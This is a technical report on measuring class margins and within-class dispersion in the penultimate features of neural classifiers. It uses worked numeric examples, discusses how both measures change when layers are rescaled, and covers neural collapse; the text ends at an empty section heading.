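# Class margin and class dispersion in neural classifiers, and how they scale when layers are rescaled

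## Features, the last layer and the generalisation gap

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes, such as cats and lorries. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights and biases, which a training procedure changes gradually until the classifier puts most of a set of labelled examples into the right class. Class margin measures how far the examples of a class lie from the border where the classifier would start to label them differently. Class dispersion measures how widely those examples scatter around their average. Researchers measure both mainly in the hope of predicting, from the training examples alone, how well the classifier will do on new ones.

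### The feature map and the head

Most neural classifiers have two parts. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) treats all the layers except the last as one function h, which turns an input x into a list of numbers h(x), called the penultimate feature. The last layer, called the head, has a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c for each class c. It computes a score for each class, called a logit, as w_c · h(x) + b_c, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

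Suppose a network has two classes, A and B, and a penultimate feature with two entries, so each feature is a point in the plane. The head has no bias, and its weight vectors are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, so A's logit is the first coordinate of the feature and B's logit is the second. Four training examples of class A have the features (4, 1.5), (4, 2.5), (6, 1.5) and (6, 2.5), the corners of a rectangle two units wide and one unit high, centred at (5, 2). Four of class B have the features (1, 4.5), (1, 5.5), (3, 4.5) and (3, 5.5), the corners of a rectangle of the same size centred at (2, 5).

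The example of A at (4, 2.5) has logits of 4 for A and 2.5 for B. Its logit gap, the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, is therefore 1.5. The gap ranges from 1.5 to 4.5 across the eight examples, and because it is always positive, the head labels all eight correctly.

### A flat boundary that is bent in input space

The network changes its answer where two logits tie, which for classes i and j means (w_i − w_j) · h + (b_i − b_j) = 0. This is a single linear equation in the feature h, so its solutions form a line if h has two entries, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane (the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane) if it has more. In the example, the equation holds when the first coordinate equals the second, so the boundary is the diagonal of the graph paper, with class A below it on the right and class B above it on the left.

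The decision boundary need not be flat in input space. The blog post *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) describes a dataset in which one class fills a disc of radius 1/3 and the other fills a ring around it, from radius 2/3 to radius 1. No straight line separates them, but a network with four hidden units can. The units compute ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so their outputs add up to |x₁| + |x₂|. If the head gives the ring class a weight of 1 on every unit and no bias, and gives the disc class zero weights and a bias of 0.6, the two logits are equal where the four features add up to 0.6. These points form a hyperplane in the four-dimensional feature space and a diamond in input space, with the disc inside it and the ring outside. ReLU networks produce boundaries with corners like these, and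 smoother activations produce curves.

Li, Ding and Gao (2018), in *On the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on toy datasets in the plane and plotted the boundary between the classes among both the inputs and the features. The boundary was a curve among the inputs and a straight line among the features, even for two datasets that no line can separate. They explain that if the training loss (the penalty for wrong or uncertain answers) goes to zero, the features must be linearly separable, because the head is linear. The earlier layers therefore have to make the classes linearly separable, and sometimes they can't. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, proved that a plain ReLU network with three units per layer cannot separate two interlocked rings in three-dimensional space, however many layers it has.

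### The generalisation gap

The aim of training a classifier is accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on new data. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) ask whether one can predict this gap from the training data and the network's parameters, without a test set.

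Training loss does not predict the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained the same networks with the same settings on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with random ones, which contain nothing that could help classify a new image. One network, a version of the Inception architecture with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy in both cases. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about what guessing gives, after training on the random ones. The gap was therefore about 14 points in the first case and 90 in the second. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet,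 with about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network still fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

Both runs on CIFAR-10 ended with perfect training accuracy, so training accuracy cannot explain the 76-point difference in test accuracy. The experiment also ruled out the explanation that the architecture allows only simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out the argument. If the family of functions that a network can represent were small enough to guarantee a small gap between training and test error, then random labels, on which test error is bound to be high, should also have produced a high training error, but they produced almost none. Regularisation, the usual name for techniques that hold a network back from memorising, does not explain the difference either. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised the Inception network's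 test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain but far too small to account for the difference. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the error.

Networks that fit their training data almost perfectly can differ widely in test accuracy even when none of the training labels are random. Jiang and colleagues show three networks with training accuracy close to 100% and training loss close to zero, whose test accuracies were 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%. The worst was trained with a fifth of its labels corrupted, but the other two, trained on uncorrupted labels, still differ by almost 15 points.

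The result led researchers to look for other quantities. A recent theory text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), lists the candidates that remain when the architecture alone can't explain generalisation: margins, the size of the weights, how compressible the network is, the geometry of the data, and the biases of the training algorithm. Class margin belongs to the first of these, and class dispersion to the geometry of the data as represented in the network's features.

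### Why distance and spread might matter

In the graph-paper example, the four features of class A come from four training photographs. A fifth photograph of the same class will give a feature near them, though probably not on top of any. The corner at (4, 2.5) is the worrying one, because a new feature a little up and to the left of it, at (3.5, 3.6), would give B the higher logit and the network would get the photograph wrong. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) give the same intuition in general terms in *Input margins can predict generalization too*: the larger the margin of a training example, the more its feature values can vary, for instance through noise, before the label changes.

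An example's feature margin is the distance from its feature to the nearest boundary of its class. The class margin summarises these distances by their minimum, a low percentile or their mean. There are two ways to make class A safer. Sliding its whole rectangle away from the diagonal raises the margin of every example and leaves the spread unchanged. Shrinking the rectangle towards its centre at (5, 2) keeps the average logit gap at 3 but moves the nearest corner further from the diagonal. Shrinking therefore raises the class margin if it is defined as the minimum or a low percentile, but not if it is defined as the mean.

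### Other names for the same things

Papers name margins inconsistently. *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (2019) and other papers use the name "output margin" for the logit gap. A hidden margin is a distance measured among the activations of a hidden layer, and the feature margin is the hidden margin at the last hidden layer. "Geometric margin" also refers to a distance rather than a difference of scores. Many authors use it for the distance of a single point, but Szymanski, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of the optimisation of the margin distribution on generalisation*, use it for the width of the empty strip that a support vector machine (a linear classifier built to make that strip as wide as possible) leaves between two classes. Their "mean margin" is the average distance of the individual points.

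The most misleading term is "class margin". *Learning Towards the Largest Margins* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the smallest angle between the weight vectors of any two classes, and calls the logit gap the "sample margin". In the example, the class margin by this definition is 90 degrees, and it would stay at 90 degrees if the two rectangles moved right up to the diagonal, because it does not depend on the features.

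Papyan and colleagues call the spread "within-class variability". Papers on face recognition and on new loss functions tend to use "intra-class compactness", usually paired with "inter-class separability", as in *Large-Margin Softmax Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2016). In *G-softmax* (2019), compactness means how close the features with the same label are to each other, so high compactness means low dispersion.

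### Input, hidden layer or output

A margin also depends on where in the network it is measured. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) warn in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that output and input margins are very different despite their similar names. The output margin is the logit gap, which takes one subtraction and is exact for a network of any depth. But this difference in scores does not by itself measure how far an input or its features would have to move to change the prediction.

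At the input, the margin is the smallest change to the photograph that produces a tie, so no smaller change to the pixels can flip the label. It is very hard to compute because the boundary is not flat. The exact problem is NP-complete, as *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) notes, and even an approximation is hard. The nearest point of the boundary may also not resemble any real input. Mouton and colleagues repeat an example from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The pixels at the border are black in every training image, yet changing them can be enough to reach the boundary, even though real digits do not vary in that direction.

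One can cut a network at any hidden layer, as Jiang and colleagues do, and treat the layers before the cut as a feature extractor and the layers after it as the classifier. If the cut comes early, the classifier is still nonlinear and its decision boundary bends, so one can only approximate the distance to it. The reason for working with penultimate features is that the classifier after them is linear, so its boundaries are hyperplanes and the distance has an exact formula.

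### The same function with different measurements

Distances among features, however, can change even when the network's outputs do not, whereas accuracy cannot. Suppose we multiply all the weights and biases of the layer that produces the features by ten, and divide the head's weights by ten. In a ReLU network, every feature becomes ten times as large and every logit stays the same. The example of A at (4, 2.5) moves to (40, 25), the head's weight vectors become (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and the logits are still 4 and 2.5. The network makes the same mistakes as before, but A's rectangle is now twenty units by ten and lies ten times as far from the diagonal. Szymanski and colleagues proved that the mean margin can be made arbitrarily large without changing how the classifier labels any point. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) gives the corresponding result for the spread of a single hidden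 unit. If its activation is scaled by s and the next layer compensates, its variance is multiplied by s² while the function stays the same.

The two measures need not change together. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists inserting a hidden unit with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights among the edits that preserve a network's function. Adding such a unit to the last hidden layer gives each feature a third coordinate that the head ignores. The distance to the boundary stays the same, but the spread of class A can become arbitrarily large.

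Training also changes the scale, as these manual edits do. Li and colleagues build on a known result about linear classifiers with separable data: under common losses, gradient descent makes the weight vector grow without limit while its direction converges. For fixed features, the logit gaps therefore keep growing long after the boundary has nearly stopped moving. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) consider networks whose output does not depend on the overall size of their weights. They compare two training schedules that yield the same predictor at every step and show that measures sensitive to weight size can grow by orders of magnitude under one of them while the test error stays flat. A raw margin of 10 in one network and 1 in another may therefore reflect only a difference in scale.

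## Computing the distance from a feature to the decision boundary

The distance from a penultimate feature to a decision boundary takes one subtraction and one division.

### The distance to one rival class

Take an example whose true class is y, pick a rival class j, and call their logits s_y and s_j. Since each logit has the form w · h + b, moving the feature from h to h + δ changes the difference between the two from s_y − s_j to

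(s_y − s_j) + (w_y − w_j) · δ.

The boundary between the two classes is where this expression equals zero, so the distance to the boundary is the length of the shortest δ that makes it zero. A dot product is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A step of a given length therefore lowers the difference most when it points in the direction exactly opposite to w_y − w_j. In that direction, each unit of distance lowers the difference by ‖w_y − w_j‖, where the double bars stand for the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The feature reaches the boundary after travelling

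d_j = (s_y − s_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖.

If the rival class has the higher logit, d_j is negative, and its absolute value is the distance the feature would have to move to reach the decision boundary.

In the running example, w_A − w_B is (1, −1), which has length √2, or about 1.41. Dividing the logit gap of each class A feature by 1.41 gives that feature's distance from the diagonal.

| Feature of class A | Logit gap | Distance to the boundary | Nearest boundary point |
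|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1.5) | 2.5 | 1.77 | (2.75, 2.75) |
| (4, 2.5) | 1.5 | 1.06 | (3.25, 3.25) |
| (6, 1.5) | 4.5 | 3.18 | (3.75, 3.75) |
| (6, 2.5) | 3.5 | 2.47 | (4.25, 4.25) |

The class A corner at (4, 2.5) is closest to the decision boundary, which it would reach by moving 0.75 left and 0.75 up, a distance of 1.06. The mean distance over the four class A examples is 2.12. Class B is the mirror image of class A, so its examples have the same four distances.

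### More than two classes

In a network with ten classes, every feature has nine pairwise distances, one for each other class. The feature margin is the smallest of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard showed in *DeepFool* (2015) that for a correctly classified feature, this is the exact distance to the edge of the class's region. They describe the region as a convex polyhedron, a solid with flat faces and no dents, where each face is the boundary with one other class.

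Let d be the smallest pairwise distance and k the rival class it belongs to. If the feature moves by less than d in any direction, the label stays the same, because a rival's score can equal the true class's score only after the feature has moved at least that rival's pairwise distance. If the feature moves by exactly d, straight towards the boundary with k, the scores of k and the true class become equal, and no other rival scores higher. The feature is then on the decision boundary, so its original distance from the boundary is exactly d.

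For a misclassified feature, the smallest pairwise distance is negative and less informative. The feature may be on the wrong side of several boundaries, and its distance to the correct class's region can be greater than its distance to any one of them. This problem does not arise with only two classes.

The class with the second-highest logit often has the nearest boundary, but not always. Suppose the running example had a third class C, with weight vector (1, −3) and bias 1.5. Its boundary with A is then the horizontal line at height 0.5, below both rectangles. The feature (4, 1.5) has logits of 4 for A, 1.5 for B and 1 for C, so B has the second-highest logit. But the length of w_A − w_C is 3, against 1.41 for w_A − w_B, so the distance to the boundary with C is 3 / 3 = 1, while the distance to the boundary with B is still 1.77. C's boundary is nearer because the gap between the logits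 of A and C shrinks faster as the feature moves toward it. Ranking the other classes by logit and by distance is sure to give the same order only if their weight vectors are all equally far from that of the true class.

Several researchers nonetheless use only the runner-up, the class with the highest logit other than the true one. Jiang and colleagues always do this. Elsayed and colleagues, who trained networks to have large margins, compared the true class with all nine other classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but with only the runner-up on ImageNet, where adding more classes increased the computation and did not help. The shortcut makes sense in earlier layers, where each additional class needs a separate calculation for every image. There is little reason for it in the last layer, where a program can compute the lengths ‖w_y − w_j‖ once and reuse them for every example. Using only the runner-up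 can overstate the margin of a correctly classified feature but can't understate it.

### Boundary points that no input can reach

If the penultimate features come out of a ReLU, none of their coordinates can be negative. The formula does not account for this restriction, so the nearest boundary point it gives may have a negative coordinate, which no input could produce.

If C's bias changes from 1.5 to −1.5, its boundary with A drops to height −0.5. The feature (6, 1.5) is 2 units from that line and 3.18 from the diagonal, so the formula gives a margin of 2. But the second coordinate can't be negative, so C can never outscore A, and the nearest boundary a real feature could cross is the diagonal, at 3.18. Without C, the running example doesn't have this problem, because the nearest boundary points in the table all have positive coordinates.

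Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, handles the restriction by searching for the nearest tie among non-negative features only. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a standard solver can find the true minimum, but it takes one solver run per rival class, where the formula takes one division. The restricted distance is never smaller than the one from the formula, so the plain feature margin is a lower bound on it. The label can't change within that margin, and sometimes it can't change until well beyond it.

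Yousefzadeh examined in detail the first test image in CIFAR-10, which a 20-layer network with 64 penultimate features correctly labels a cat. The nearest decision boundary to the image's feature was with bird, at a distance of 2.546, and the furthest was 3.849 away. The features of 437 training images and 69 test images were within 2.546 of the cat's feature, so the network must label all of them cats too. Yousefzadeh also searched for an image that the network would map exactly to the nearest boundary point and found one, but it looked very different from the original photograph.

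### Earlier layers

At earlier layers, where the boundary bends, Elsayed and colleagues replace each logit with its tangent, the linear function that has the same value and the same slopes at the example's current position. The derivation for the head then applies without change, and the distance to rival j comes out as approximately

(s_y − s_j) / ‖∇s_y − ∇s_j‖.

Here ∇s_y is the gradient of the true class's logit, which lists how fast that logit changes with each entry of the chosen layer. Researchers call this estimate of the distance the first-order or Taylor approximation. Jiang and colleagues apply it at the input and three hidden layers of each network, then divide by the square root of the total variance to remove the effect of scale.

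Elsayed and colleagues add about one millionth to the denominator to keep the division stable when the two gradients are nearly identical. Their formula also covers other ways of measuring length. If the length of a move is the largest change in any single entry, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute differences between the gradients' entries. For the corner at (4, 2.5), the distance is then 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, which corresponds to moving 0.75 to the left and 0.75 up. Feature margins in this report are always Euclidean.

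The approximation is exact at the penultimate layer, because the gradient of a logit with respect to the penultimate feature is the class's weight vector, and the formula reduces to the one for the head. In a ReLU network it can also be exact at earlier layers, because the network is piecewise linear and changes slope only where a unit switches on or off. If no unit switches within the estimated distance of the example's feature, the linear approximation matches the network throughout that region and the estimate is exact.

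The estimate can be wrong when units switch on or off between the feature and the boundary. This happens in the ring-and-disc network from the previous section, whose logits tie on the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| = 0.6. At the point (0.9, 0.1) in the ring, the logit gap is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the difference of the gradients is (1, 1), with length 1.41, so the estimated distance is 0.4/1.41 = 0.28. But a step of that length in the direction of steepest descent ends at (0.7, −0.1), where the ring's logit is 0.8 and the disc's is still 0.6. The step misses the boundary because x₂ changes sign along the way, which switches one unit off and another on and changes the slope. The nearest point of the diamond is its corner at (0.6, 0), which is 0.32 away.

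### Searching for the boundary step by step

One remedy is to recompute the gradients where the first step ended and step again. DeepFool does this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed it to find the smallest change to an image that fools a classifier. At each step it computes the approximate distance to the boundary with each rival class, moves to the nearest of these approximate boundaries, and repeats until the label changes. The search tends to stop on the boundary, so DeepFool finally lengthens the total displacement by 2% to cross it.

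In the ring-and-disc network, the second step lands exactly on the nearest boundary point. At (0.7, −0.1) the gap is 0.2 and the difference of the gradients is (1, −1), so the step moves 0.1 left and 0.1 up to (0.6, 0), the corner of the diamond.

The search is greedy. It takes the step that looks best each time and never reconsiders, so it may miss the smallest displacement, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge. In their tests, it found slightly smaller changes than an older method that solved a series of optimisation problems, and it was much faster. For one CIFAR-10 network, it took about 1.1 seconds per image on a 2015 laptop, compared with more than 50 seconds for the older method.

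Mouton's (2024) doctoral thesis, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, adapts DeepFool from fooling networks to measuring margins. The modified search takes only a fraction of each step, can step back if it overshoots the boundary, keeps values within the range of the data, and stops once the distance has settled. Mouton measured input margins in ten CIFAR-10 networks with this search and with a general-purpose optimiser that looks directly for the nearest point where two classes tie. With any step fraction below one, the modified search found nearer boundary points than the optimiser did. The optimiser, which Mouton had previously relied on as the most precise method available, had therefore not been finding the true minimum.

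Mouton then used the new search to check the Taylor approximation on 500 training images per network. The two methods agreed for images close to the boundary. The approximation got worse as the distance to the boundary grew, and it was hard to predict whether it would be too high or too low. At the input, it overstated the mean margin for all ten CIFAR-10 networks but was nearly right for ten networks trained on CINIC-10, another image dataset. At the first hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, it was sometimes much too high and sometimes much too low.

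Errors of that size mostly don't spoil comparisons between networks. Mouton ranked the networks in a public collection of 550 by their mean margin at the first hidden layer and compared the result with their ranking by test accuracy. The average rank correlation (1 for a perfect match, 0 for none) was 0.51 with the Taylor approximation and 0.53 with the better of two versions of the search. The searches for that comparison, at the input and at the hidden layer, took about 14 days on one graphics processor. About 10 of those days went to the hidden layer, where a single image can have 512,000 activations. The direct optimiser needs even more computation. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, used it for input margins alone and had to solve 8.91 million optimisation problems for their MNIST networks and as many again for their CIFAR-10 networks, on 240 processor cores.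 The Taylor approximation seems good enough for most purposes, and at the penultimate layer it is exact.

### From many distances to one class margin

A class with 5,000 training images has 5,000 feature margins, so we need a way to summarize them. The traditional choice is the minimum, which comes from support vector machines and is also how Elsayed and colleagues define the margin. It guarantees that no training example of the class is closer to the boundary, but it depends on a single example. Suppose class A had a fifth example at (3.2, 3.0), with a logit gap of 0.2 and a feature margin of 0.14. The minimum would fall from 1.06 to 0.14, while the mean would fall only from 2.12 to 1.73. Jiang and colleagues reject the minimum as "brittle and sensitive to outliers", and one mislabelled photograph can be such an outlier.

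A low percentile is a compromise that protects against a few bad labels but not against many. The fifth percentile is the distance that 95% of the class's examples reach or exceed, so in a class of 5,000 it ignores the 250 examples with the smallest distances. If a tenth of the labels in a class are wrong and those examples have the smallest margins, the fifth percentile mostly describes the mislabelled examples.

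The mean margin is easy to compute and varies little from sample to sample, which is presumably why it is popular. Mouton and colleagues use it throughout. But Theunissen and colleagues plotted the input margins behind their averages and found that most of the distributions had a long tail of very large values, so the mean, unlike the median, somewhat overstates the typical margin.

A more serious difficulty is that a mean margin combines different kinds of example. Theunissen and colleagues gave some training images wrong labels and, in other networks, replaced some images with random noise. The altered examples generally ended up with smaller margins than the unaltered ones in the same network. The wrong labels clearly raised the error on new data, but on MNIST the noise images did almost no harm to accuracy. A low mean margin can therefore come from examples that harm accuracy or from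 examples that barely affect it. The researchers conclude that means are comparable only between networks whose training data contain similar proportions of both kinds of example. They measured margins at the input, but Mouton's thesis reports that the results extend to hidden layers. Comparisons between classes have the same problem, since some classes contain more mislabelled or odd images than others.

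Jiang and colleagues describe the distribution at each layer with five numbers instead of one: the median, the two quartiles, and the most extreme values that are not outliers by the usual rule for box plots. With four layers, that makes 20 numbers per network. They also tried the first five moments (the mean, a measure of spread, and three higher ones), which worked nearly as well, though higher moments are hard to estimate from a sample. Twenty numbers don't rank networks on their own, so to turn them into a prediction, they had to fit a regression to hundreds of networks whose test accuracy they already knew.

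Most of the studies drop misclassified examples. Jiang and colleagues do so partly because their best predictor uses the logarithms of the distances, and misclassified examples have negative distances, which have no logarithm. Dropping them hardly matters if the network gets nearly every training image right, but otherwise it can matter a good deal. Suppose class A has an example at (3, 4), on the wrong side of the diagonal, with a margin of −0.71. Keeping it lowers the mean margin to 1.56 and the minimum to −0.71, while dropping it leaves them at 2.12 and 1.06. A class on which the network does badly may then look as safe as one on which it makes no mistakes, so anyone who drops these examples should at least report how many there were.

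The last choice is how many examples to use. Theunissen and colleagues used 10,000 training images per network. Mouton and colleagues used 5,000, and found that 500 were enough to rank the networks in some groups while others needed about 5,000. Going from 5,000 to the whole training set changed the rank correlation by at most 0.039. But these figures are for means over all classes together. Five thousand random images from CIFAR-10 give about 500 per class, which is probably plenty for a class mean, while the same number from ImageNet gives about five. At the penultimate layer each image needs only one pass through the network, so it is usually simplest to use them all.

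Adding examples can lower a minimum but never raise it, so a class with more images tends to have a smaller minimum distance even if its features have the same distribution. If we pick two of A's four examples at random, we miss the corner at (4, 2.5) half the time, and the minimum is then 1.77 or 2.47 instead of 1.06. The mean of two random examples also usually differs from the mean of all four, but it is too high as often as it is too low.

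## Computing the spread within each class

The feature margin depends on the head's weights, but the spread of a class depends only on the features and their labels.

### From the class mean to a single number

The class mean is the coordinate-wise average of a class's features. It is (5, 2) for class A and (2, 5) for class B, the centres of the two rectangles. A feature's deviation is the feature minus its class mean. Class A's four deviations are (−1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5), (1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5).

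The within-class covariance is a square table with one row and one column per coordinate. Its diagonal entries are the average squared deviations in each coordinate, and the other entries are the average products of the deviations in two different coordinates. For class A, the diagonal entries are 1 and 0.25, and the other entries are zero because the sides of the rectangle run parallel to the axes. The sum of the diagonal entries, called the trace, is the within-class variance, which is 1.25 for class A.

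The trace of the covariance matrix equals the average squared distance from the features to their mean, so a program can compute it without building the matrix. Every corner of A's rectangle lies at a squared distance of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 from the centre, so the trace for A is 1.25. For a layer with 4,096 units, the full matrix has almost 17 million entries, while the average squared distance is a single number that the program can compute with a running sum.

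The square root of the variance is the root-mean-square distance to the mean, which we will call the class dispersion. It is 1.12 for both classes. The mean distance, which averages the distances without squaring them, is also 1.12 for class A, but only because its four features are equally far from the class mean. The two measures differ if we add a fifth feature at (10, 2), which moves the class mean to (6, 2).

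| Measure of class A's spread | Four features | With a fifth at (10, 2) | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-class variance | 1.25 | 5.00 | squared length |
| Root-mean-square distance to the mean | 1.12 | 2.24 | length |
| Mean distance to the mean | 1.12 | 1.82 | length |
| Mean squared distance between two random features | 2.50 | 10.00 | squared length |

Squaring gives outliers extra weight, so the root-mean-square distance doubles while the mean distance rises by about 60%. Spread includes distance in every direction, even directions that carry no risk of a wrong label. The new feature, for example, increases the spread even though it is 5.66 from the decision boundary (the diagonal), farther than any other feature in its class.

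The last row is always twice the first. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for features drawn independently. A training method that pulls pairs of same-class features together therefore also reduces the variance. The last column matters because a margin is a length. A's mean margin of 2.12 can sensibly be compared with its dispersion of 1.12, but not with its variance of 1.25, which is a squared length.

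### Moving one half of a class onto the other

Variance measures spread around a single mean, but the features of some classes form several clusters. Suppose a network maps every photograph of a lorry's front to one point and every photograph of a lorry's side to another point ten units away, with equal numbers of each. The class mean lies halfway between the two points, where there are no features, and the variance is 25. A class scattered evenly over a sphere of radius 5 has the same variance but no separate clusters.

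Solomon, Greenewald and Nagaraja (2020), in *k-Variance*, proposed a measure that separates such cases. It works as follows:

1. Draw k features at random from the class, and then another k.
2. Pair each feature of one group with a feature of the other so that the total cost of moving one group onto the other is as small as possible. This smallest cost gives what mathematicians call a Wasserstein distance.
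3. Repeat with new draws and average the cost per feature.

The original version uses the squared distance as the transport cost. Solomon and colleagues halve the result, so that k = 1 gives the ordinary variance, and multiply it by a factor that offsets the fall in transport cost as k grows. *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to network features, using the unsquared distance and no extra factors. This version, called the Wasserstein-1 k-variance, therefore has units of distance, whereas an ordinary variance has units of squared distance.

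Class A's four features can be split into two pairs in three ways. If the two left corners form one pair and the two right corners the other, each feature moves 2 units to reach a feature in the other pair. In the other two splits, each feature is directly above or below a feature in the other pair, so it moves 1 unit. The average distance over the three splits is (2 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 1.33.

For the lorries, two single photographs show different views half the time, so the average transport cost at k = 1 is 5. With 100 photographs in each group, both groups contain roughly 50 of each view, and only the surplus has to move from one view to the other. The formula that Solomon and colleagues derive for two-point classes gives an average of about 5.6 such moves per 100 features, so the cost falls to 0.56, while the variance is still 25.

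If a class fills a high-dimensional space, a random feature rarely has a close neighbour, however many features we draw. The distance between groups then falls roughly as k^(−1/d), where k is the number of features per group and d is the number of dimensions, compared with 1/√k for tight clusters. Increasing k from 10 to 1,000 would cut the distance by 90% in the clustered class and by about 7% in a class that fills 64 dimensions. The 1/√k rate lasts only until the distances inside the clusters start to matter.

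A low k-variance can also result from data lying in few dimensions, so it doesn't prove that the data is clustered. Solomon and colleagues tested clouds of equal variance in a 1,000-dimensional space, each confined to a flat subspace, and the k-variance fell faster when the subspace had fewer dimensions. They also compared single clouds with pairs of clusters of the same total variance. The pairs had the smaller k-variance in three or more dimensions, but not reliably in one or two.

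The matching time grows with the cube of k. Chuang and colleagues sampled about 200 training images per class and split them once into halves of about 100. They prove that the variance of an estimate from one split is at most 4/k times the within-class variance, so with k = 100 its standard error is at most a fifth of the class dispersion.

### Within-class and between-class variance

Total variance ignores the labels and measures the spread of all features around the global mean, which is (3.5, 3.5) in the example. Each class mean lies 2.12 from that point. The average squared distance from the class means to the global mean is therefore 4.5, and this is the between-class variance. With equal class sizes, as in the example, the total is exactly the sum of the two parts:

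total variance = within-class variance + between-class variance = 1.25 + 4.5 = 5.75.

The split is exact because the deviations within a class sum to zero, so the cross terms cancel. We can check this on class A. The squared distances of its features from the global mean are 4.25, 1.25, 10.25 and 7.25, which average 5.75.

More than three quarters of the total variance comes from the distance between the classes. Total variance is a poor measure of class dispersion because it also rises when a network moves two compact classes further apart. Jiang and colleagues nonetheless use it to normalise their margins.

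### Neural collapse and NC1

Training usually continues after a network labels every training example correctly. Papyan and colleagues call this stage the terminal phase, and they measured the features of three kinds of network on seven image datasets as training went through it. They found a pattern that they named neural collapse, with four parts:

- The features of each class gather at their class mean (NC1).
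- The class means, measured from the global mean, become equally long and equally far apart in angle, as far apart as possible (NC2). Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron.
- The head's weight vectors line up with the class means (NC3).
- The network assigns each feature to the class with the nearest mean (NC4).

The running example has the last three properties if we subtract the average weight vector from both of the head's weight vectors, which doesn't change any predictions, but it lacks the first. If it collapsed fully, each rectangle would shrink to its centre, the within-class variance would be zero, and all eight examples would have the same feature margin of 2.12.

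To track the shrinkage, Papyan and colleagues compute

NC1 = trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C,

where Σ_W is the within-class covariance averaged over all classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the global mean, and C is the number of classes. The superscript plus marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B in the directions where the class means differ and is zero in all others. NC1 therefore counts within-class spread only in directions that separate the classes. In the example there is one such direction, at right angles to the diagonal. The within-class variance along it is 0.625 and the between-class variance is 4.5, so NC1 is 0.625 / 4.5 / 2 = 0.069.

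Many papers replace this formula with a simpler one, the within-class variance divided by the between-class variance, and still call it NC1. For the same eight features, the simpler ratio is 0.28, four times Papyan's NC1. A hidden unit with zero weight in the head raises the simpler ratio but leaves Papyan's NC1 unchanged if the unit's mean output is the same in both classes.

Neither version reaches zero in practice. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained ReLU networks with six hidden layers and found that NC1 in the last hidden layer fell from 1.25 to 0.004 on MNIST and from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10. They also split each class in half and compared the correlations between units in the two halves. The correlations became less consistent between the halves as the class collapsed. This can happen because a correlation is divided by the size of the variation,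 so shrinking the variation does not by itself change the correlation.

How far collapse goes also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained one network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with six optimisers. The final NC1 was 0.05 with plain stochastic gradient descent, 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW, which differs from Adam only in how it shrinks the weights at each step. Training error was almost zero with all six. Zhao and colleagues point out that there is no agreed value below which a network counts as collapsed, so it is better to report NC1 than to say whether collapse occurred.

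### The fall from layer to layer

Within-class spread also shrinks relative to between-class spread as features pass through a trained network. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Gawade, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this decrease in networks without activation functions. The formula uses the simple ratio of variances and assumes that the classes are equally large and placed symmetrically in the input data. Under these conditions, every layer multiplies the ratio by the same factor, about 1 − r/N, where N is the number of units per layer and r is a rate that depends on the data and the architecture.

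Over L layers the ratio falls to about e^(−rL/N) times its value at the input. With r = 20, 16 layers of 256 units would reduce it to about 29%. In wide networks r depends on depth and width only through L/N, so 32 layers of 512 units would reduce the ratio by the same factor.

Gawade and colleagues also trained linear networks, in which the spread fell more slowly in the first layers and then by the predicted factor. In a nonlinear network with three hidden layers, the spread fell more in the deeper layers than the theory predicted. The law therefore explains why depth compresses classes and why width weakens the effect, but it can't yet predict the amount of compression in a ReLU network.

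### What remains on large datasets

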